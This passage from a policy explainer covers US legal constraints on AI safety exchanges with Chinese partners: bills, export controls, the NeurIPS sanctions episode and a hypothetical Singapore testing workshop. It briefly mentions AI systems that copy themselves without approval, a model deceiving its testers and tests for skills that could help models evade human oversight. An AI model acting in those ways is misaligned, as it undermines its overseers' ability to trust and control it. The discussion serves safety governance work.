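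Hawley's ban would be much wider than Wolf's. It would bind private citizens and companies instead of two agencies, apply regardless of federal funding, and carry criminal penalties. A joint study of AI safety is AI research, so the ban would cover it unless Congress added an exemption. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

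The SIRA Act, a bill from May 2026 that the Select Committee supports, is narrower. It would cover only federally funded researchers who work with partners linked to government restriction lists. A professor with a federal award could not conduct a joint study with Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but a meeting to discuss published findings might remain lawful because the bill concerns conducting research. It would not affect an engineer at a company without federal research money. The bill will lapse in January unless it passes by then.

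Research restrictions can also become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House version for fiscal 2026 contained Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal funds to researchers who worked with many Chinese institutions, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a common text. Given what happened to the SAFE Research Act, it seems too early to treat any research restriction in the House version as likely to become law before they do.

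## How AI safety exchanges can limit legal risk, and what that costs

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, Americans may lawfully hold most kinds of AI safety exchange with Chinese partners, and they already hold many. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel cites a count of 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. The count comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety.

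### Exchanges that already take place

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, was first housed at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Signatories of the group's statements include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and two scientists based in Canada, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

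The group has met five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li. None of the meetings was in the United States, though this may have nothing to do with American law. The scientists usually publish a statement. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, such as building systems that copy themselves without human approval. In Venice they called for developers to show their own governments that their systems would stay within such limits, according to the statement printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Statements like these carry very little legal risk because they are public and contain no controlled technology.

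Think tanks run another kind of exchange. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, with private money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They have published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, attended several Track 2 meetings in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that participants can discuss sensitive issues more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026).

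Officials sometimes use these meetings too. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in Biden's White House, said her side used Track 2 talks to try out ideas for restoring military contacts, which China had cut off in 2022, and then negotiated them officially. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says years of such talks made possible the 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. He took part in the talks himself, so he may overrate them. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, which recommends that donors support FAR.AI for its work on the dialogues, describes public discussions of what Track 2 achieves as often "extremely fuzzy".

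American and Chinese researchers also write AI safety papers together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in the field and stayed ahead, although their chart omits incomplete data from 2023 and 2024. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author. Larger joint works have authors from many countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a contributor from Concordia AI and others from Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment.

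Conferences are the most open form of contact. Bengio and Alondra Nelson were among the speakers at a safety forum that Concordia AI held at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). The Wolf Amendment would have restricted Nelson's dealings with China when she led OSTP for part of 2022, but it does not apply to her as a private scholar.

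### The NeurIPS sanctions mistake

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference whose parent foundation is in California, is the clearest recent case of organisers narrowing an exchange for legal reasons. In March 2026 it announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions, and its handbook linked to a government search tool. The rule effectively excluded companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

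Senior researchers in China immediately resigned from their roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott. It complained that NeurIPS was excluding people based on one country's sanctions list, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

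The law did not require the rule. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and explained that the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The Transmitter reported that NeurIPS replaced the link with one to the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. NASA's Ames centre had made much the same mistake with the Kepler astronomers in 2013. NeurIPS corrected its rule months before the conference opens in December, so authors lost less than the astronomers did. But the episode may have persuaded some Chinese researchers to send their work elsewhere.

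The engineering association IEEE had a similar problem in 2019. After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It let them return a few days later, after the department clarified that the export rules allowed them to review.

Neither case involved a meeting specifically about AI safety, and there is no known, well-documented case of organisers cancelling or moving such a meeting because of American law. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this never happens, because organisers often keep guest lists private and a researcher who turns down an invitation on a lawyer's advice has no reason to announce it.

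### Third countries, neutral venues and private money

Adding participants from a third country helps most where the Wolf Amendment applies, because it can turn a bilateral activity into a multilateral one. A professor using NASA money would need that change, but a privately funded workshop would not. The added participants also do not change how export controls apply, since those cover each person who receives controlled information.

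There are political reasons to invite a wider group anyway. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) argue in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, that a wider guest list makes an event look less like a contest between two powers and may make it less controversial to outsiders. A wider guest list also makes some conversations harder. Americans and Chinese who want to discuss how their own governments would react to a runaway AI system may say less in front of a dozen other people.

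Meeting in a third country mainly avoids problems at the border. Chinese guests can attend a meeting in Singapore without an American visa, and Americans can attend without taking their laptops into China. But American export rules still apply in Singapore, and Americans can still be questioned at the airport when they return, as Gang Chen was. A neutral venue also costs more, so organisers tend to send senior people rather than students. Chinese doctoral students at American universities may also stay away for fear of being refused re-entry to the United States.

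Private money removes more legal risk than either of these measures. If a foundation pays for the whole exchange, the Wolf Amendment does not apply, and neither do the conditions of a federal grant. The government also has no grant money to recover under the False Claims Act. But a professor who holds a federal grant for other work must keep the exchange separate from that work, including the hours she and her students are paid for and any computers the grant bought. She may also have to report the foundation's support to her federal funder.

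A workshop's funding source also affects who listens to its results. Li argues that the people who attend privately funded dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy move in largely separate professional circles. A workshop without official money therefore carries less legal risk, but Washington can more easily ignore it.

### Published work and affiliation checks

Keeping to published work gives the best protection against export-control charges and still leaves plenty to discuss. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists subjects that participants can discuss without revealing sensitive information, including lessons from each country's regulation, rules for testing models before release, and ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally.

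They admit that some of these talks would be more productive if participants could discuss problems they had seen in unreleased models. A company that has just seen its newest system deceive its testers may have the most useful finding to share but be unable to discuss it. One solution is to publish the finding first and discuss it afterwards, but that takes time, and some findings are too dangerous to publish.

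Even careful speakers reveal information through the topics they choose. Guest and Williams point out that if an American company's staff keep returning to AI-assisted cyberattacks, their listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company's models have become better at them. That is not usually an export violation, but it may be the kind of leak that worries a government most.

Some experts also narrow their subject for political reasons. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground between the two countries. It compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents and leaves out topics that seemed too sensitive, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. Avoiding these topics makes agreement more likely, but they may be the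 ones on which the two sides most need to understand each other.

Checking affiliations prevents a different mistake, which is sending something controlled to an organisation on the Entity List or dealing with someone under Treasury sanctions. The organiser has to check the right list and what it forbids. A partner on the Entity List may hear a published talk, while any dealings with a partner under full Treasury sanctions may be prohibited. NeurIPS is an example of the problems that can arise when an organiser uses a tool that merges several lists.

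Strict screening can also exclude the partners most worth meeting. An organiser who refuses everyone on the Entity List cannot invite Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. For many safety meetings, inviting them and restricting the agenda to published work would make more sense.

### Telling lawyers, employers and the government

Written legal advice may stop a participant from breaking a rule she did not know about, and it is evidence that she acted in good faith if someone later accuses her. Hu's acquittal rested partly on what his university had told him about the Wolf Amendment, but he lost his job and went through a trial. Prosecutors are not bound by a private lawyer's opinion, and a defendant who relies on one in court usually has to show it to the prosecution. Good faith also gives less protection from civil export penalties, which do not require intent.

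A small nonprofit may not be able to afford legal advice, and lawyers have more reason to warn clients than to reassure them. Organisers will get more useful answers by asking about a specific agenda and guest list than by asking whether they may "work with China".

Hidden ties caused the most trouble in the academic cases, and participants can avoid them by disclosing the exchange fully to their employers. They should say where they are going, who will be there, who is paying and whether they expect further work to follow. But disclosure also gives employers a chance to refuse, and universities often refuse activities that the law allows.

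Disclosure conflicts with the secrecy that some organisers want. Guest and colleagues suggest a rule that nobody repeats who said what, and considering whether to keep the guest list confidential too. The rule need not conflict with disclosure, because an employer seldom needs to know who made which remark. A secret guest list is riskier for a professor who must report foreign contacts. Organisers could avoid the problem by telling every guest from the start that employers may see the list.

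Telling the government about an exchange in advance makes it look less secretive, and officials may warn of a problem the organisers have missed. But giving notice does not make illegal activity legal. It is also unclear whom to tell, because no agency is in charge of AI safety contacts with China. A notice could prompt an investigation, or a letter from a member of Congress who dislikes the event.

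Reporting an exchange to the US government may also frighten the Chinese participants. If they think the Americans will report every remark, they will say only what they would say in public. Sending the government a short notice with the agenda and giving it a general briefing afterwards would do less damage than a detailed account of individuals. The Americans should tell the Chinese participants about both the notice and the briefing.

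### A two-day workshop in Singapore

Suppose a university in Illinois, an AI company in San Francisco and a laboratory in Shanghai want to compare how they test models for dangerous capabilities. They choose to meet in Singapore, where a local university lends them a room, and a foundation pays for the meeting. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes a project on a similar subject, how Chinese and Western institutions could align their safety tests or recognise each other's.

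The two sides must first agree on which capabilities to test. Kimmel polled former officials and Track 2 participants on 12 possible topics for government talks, and they rated the risk that AI could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons among the highest for value and feasibility combined. The answer keys for tests of this risk are also the most dangerous to share. Partly for this reason, Bucknall and colleagues judge that it is harder for rivals to work together on evaluations than on common protocols.

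So the partners divide the subject. On the first day they compare how each decides that a model is too dangerous to release and how each reports its results, without revealing any questions from their biological tests. On the second day they jointly test a model with public weights for skills that could help it evade human oversight, a field in which Guest and Williams think outsiders can safely share technical details. But they don't learn whether the American and Chinese biological tests measure the same thing, which they would need to know before accepting each other's results.

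**The university** must decide whether its professor can go. She has a grant from the National Science Foundation, which no longer funds work with restricted Chinese institutions, so the university checks the laboratory's legal name and its parent organisation. If the laboratory is not restricted, she may attend, and the workshop's sponsoring foundation pays for her time. Students on her grant stay at home, even if the workshop would suit their research. If the laboratory is restricted, the university may send a colleague with no federal grant. The professor declares any trip she makes in writing, because even a lawful trip could look much worse three years later if she had failed to mention it.

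**The company** has to decide what its engineers may bring. Its lawyers allow published results but forbid closed weights and *elicitation techniques*, the methods testers use to get the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks and which companies later built into products. A newer technique of this kind could help the Shanghai laboratory improve its own models.

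Withholding such techniques makes the joint test less useful. If the Americans score 70 and the Chinese score 50 on the same model, the difference may come from the Americans' better technique, which the American engineers could not explain. The partners can avoid this by agreeing to use only published techniques on the second day, but then both may underestimate what the model can do.

The Shanghai team would also like to try the company's closed model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 briefing, reports that the Commerce Department had used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because of fears that adversaries could get around its safeguards. The company therefore has to check whether a similar order covers its model. Alternatively, the team could give its questions to the company, which would run them and return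 a single overall score. The company would reveal much less that way, but the team would have to trust the score. Bucknall and colleagues mention early systems that could keep the test questions private during such an exchange.

The Chinese laboratory has to decide how much to reveal about itself. The Americans need to know who owns it, who funds it and whether it does military work. Answering honestly could end the project, but the Americans could be put at risk if the laboratory lies. It also has to follow Chinese rules on data and state secrets, which an American lawyer cannot interpret for it. And it must decide whether its staff gain enough from a workshop where the American company shares nothing new about its models.

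The most difficult moment of the workshop is likely to be dinner, when someone may ask the American engineer how her team raised a score so quickly, and she may feel it would be rude not to answer. The organisers can make refusing easier by giving everyone a one-page note beforehand that lists what they can't discuss, so that anyone who declines to answer is understood to be following a rule.

If the partners later write a paper together and the company keeps the right to block it, the findings may lose the export exemption for fundamental research. The professor should also leave her federal grant out of the acknowledgements if it paid for none of the work, because the House Select Committee treated such acknowledgements as evidence against NASA's grantees.

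### What only the government can provide

A Commerce Department licence would let the company share something specific, such as a set of test questions. It works poorly for conversation, because an applicant has to describe what it wants to send and to whom, and good questions come up unexpectedly. The Wolf certification has the same weakness. A small nonprofit would also struggle to prepare an application for every meeting.

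Published guidance would help more people with fewer drawbacks. The Commerce Department could state whether a test score counts as technology, and how much explanation a researcher may add to a score before it does. IEEE's experience in 2019 suggests that one clear answer can reopen an exchange within days. But the department can change its guidance, and the Justice Department or a grant agency could still disagree with it.

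A *safe harbour* would go further by promising no penalties for participants who meet certain conditions. These might include a written agenda, a public summary, and a ban on closed weights and military partners. Export law already has a similar provision for people who exchange information to fix a software vulnerability. The Commerce Department could extend this to warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, which would help researchers who want to alert a few laboratories without publishing their methods.

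Congress would probably have to act to protect exchanges from grant rules and criminal statutes, but its pending bills on research with China mostly add restrictions. In the essay, Li asks Congress for something more modest, a guarantee that research funding will not depend on avoiding Chinese partners. That would help professors, but it would not change a company's obligations under export controls.

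An official sponsor could tell participants what the government wants them to avoid and defend them if others attacked the meeting. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in such dialogues, told NPR that the dialogues need some support from both governments to work. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors. Kimmel thinks public support from the two leaders would give people "top-cover" for practical work. The September summit provided some of that, but participants could not rely on a presidential statement as a legal defence.

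It is hard to say which agency should be the sponsor. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing models but cannot regulate, and the White House forced out its new head in April 2026 after four days. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has little experience with AI. If OSTP were the sponsor, the Wolf Amendment would apply. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, so it knows about nuclear risks but would be an awkward host for Chinese visitors.

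Official sponsorship also makes an exchange depend on politics. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 did not continue after the change of US president, but the Brookings–Tsinghua talks did. Sponsorship therefore seems most useful for exchanges that need sensitive information, and least useful for those that can rely on published papers and foundation money.

### The security objection

A legal exchange can still help a rival, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. For example, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of what they prefer, makes a model both easier to control and more useful. Guest and Williams add that safety research on how models work internally seems to have helped others build models that can handle longer texts. The researchers may not have foreseen this, so asking participants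 to share only safety research does not solve the problem.

The partner may also serve the Chinese state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence receives central government funding, and China's main network of AI safety institutions includes agencies with direct government ties. Western researchers often cannot tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion. Guest and colleagues would not exclude Chinese participants for this reason. They note that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, a Cold War series on nuclear weapons, were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

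Such ties are part of the reason for talking. A Chinese scientist without influence in Beijing would be a safer guest, but could do little to change what Chinese laboratories build. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials also argue safety talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing can use the same talks to learn about America. It probably gains more when the subject is technique, since American companies are still ahead, as Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA.

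Americans can learn from China too. Chinese researchers were producing 50 to 60 AI safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which cites a Concordia AI database. Anyone can read those papers without attending a workshop, but readers can judge a result more easily after questioning the person who produced it.

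A Cold War example suggests what AI safety exchanges can share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. An agreed format for reporting AI incidents can easily be shared on the same basis, but a new elicitation technique cannot, because the method that exposes a dangerous ability can also improve the product.

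### Why the remaining risk falls unevenly

Researchers of Chinese origin are likely to bear most of the risk that remains after these precautions. No figures exist on who faces legal trouble over AI safety exchanges, so this is an inference from the earlier cases, many of which began with a Chinese affiliation. A scientist who studied in Beijing is more likely than her colleagues to have former classmates at a listed university, an old honorary post or a joint paper she has forgotten. She therefore has more to disclose and more chances to make a mistake on the form.

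The work of an exchange can add to this, because organisers naturally ask a Chinese-speaking colleague to write the invitations, translate the questions and clear up misunderstandings. An investigator who later reads the emails would find her name on most of them, even if someone else chose the guests and the agenda. If she is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence, the deemed-export rule also limits what her colleagues may show her. Without that status, a refused visa could also end her career in the United States.

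Some organisers may respond by leaving such people out. That would be unfair and could be illegal discrimination. The exchange would also lose the people best able to notice when the two sides are using the same word differently. Organisers would do better to put every participant through the same checks, share out the correspondence, and pay for independent legal advice for anyone who wants it, because a company's lawyer represents the company, whose interests may differ from an employee's if something goes wrong.

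### Where the NASA and grant cases stop being a guide

The Hu and Tao cases differ from privately funded AI work because both concerned what a scientist had told a university that received federal grants. An engineer whose company pays for her trip makes no promise to NASA about China and files no grant application from which she could omit a post. She can still commit a crime by lying to a federal agent, but there is no grant form on which to base the usual fraud charge.

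Disclosure protects an engineer less than a professor. A professor who reports a Chinese post has usually done most of what a grant agency asks, but an engineer who tells her employer about a Chinese partner still needs an export licence to share controlled technology with that partner. If her employer approves the sharing without a licence, both may be liable.

Most of the accused professors did open research, which made it difficult to say what China had gained. An AI company, by contrast, may have spent billions of dollars on secret weights and training methods. An employee who gave them away could face a trade secret case with an obvious victim, so the suspicion that looked exaggerated in many academic cases could be justified in some AI cases.

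Many private AI companies, however, sell to the government, and one with a Pentagon contract may have promised to protect certain information or report foreign ties. If it knowingly gave a false assurance to get paid, the False Claims Act could apply to it as it does to a university. An engineer therefore has reason to ask what her company has promised its government customers before assuming that the grant cases are irrelevant to her.
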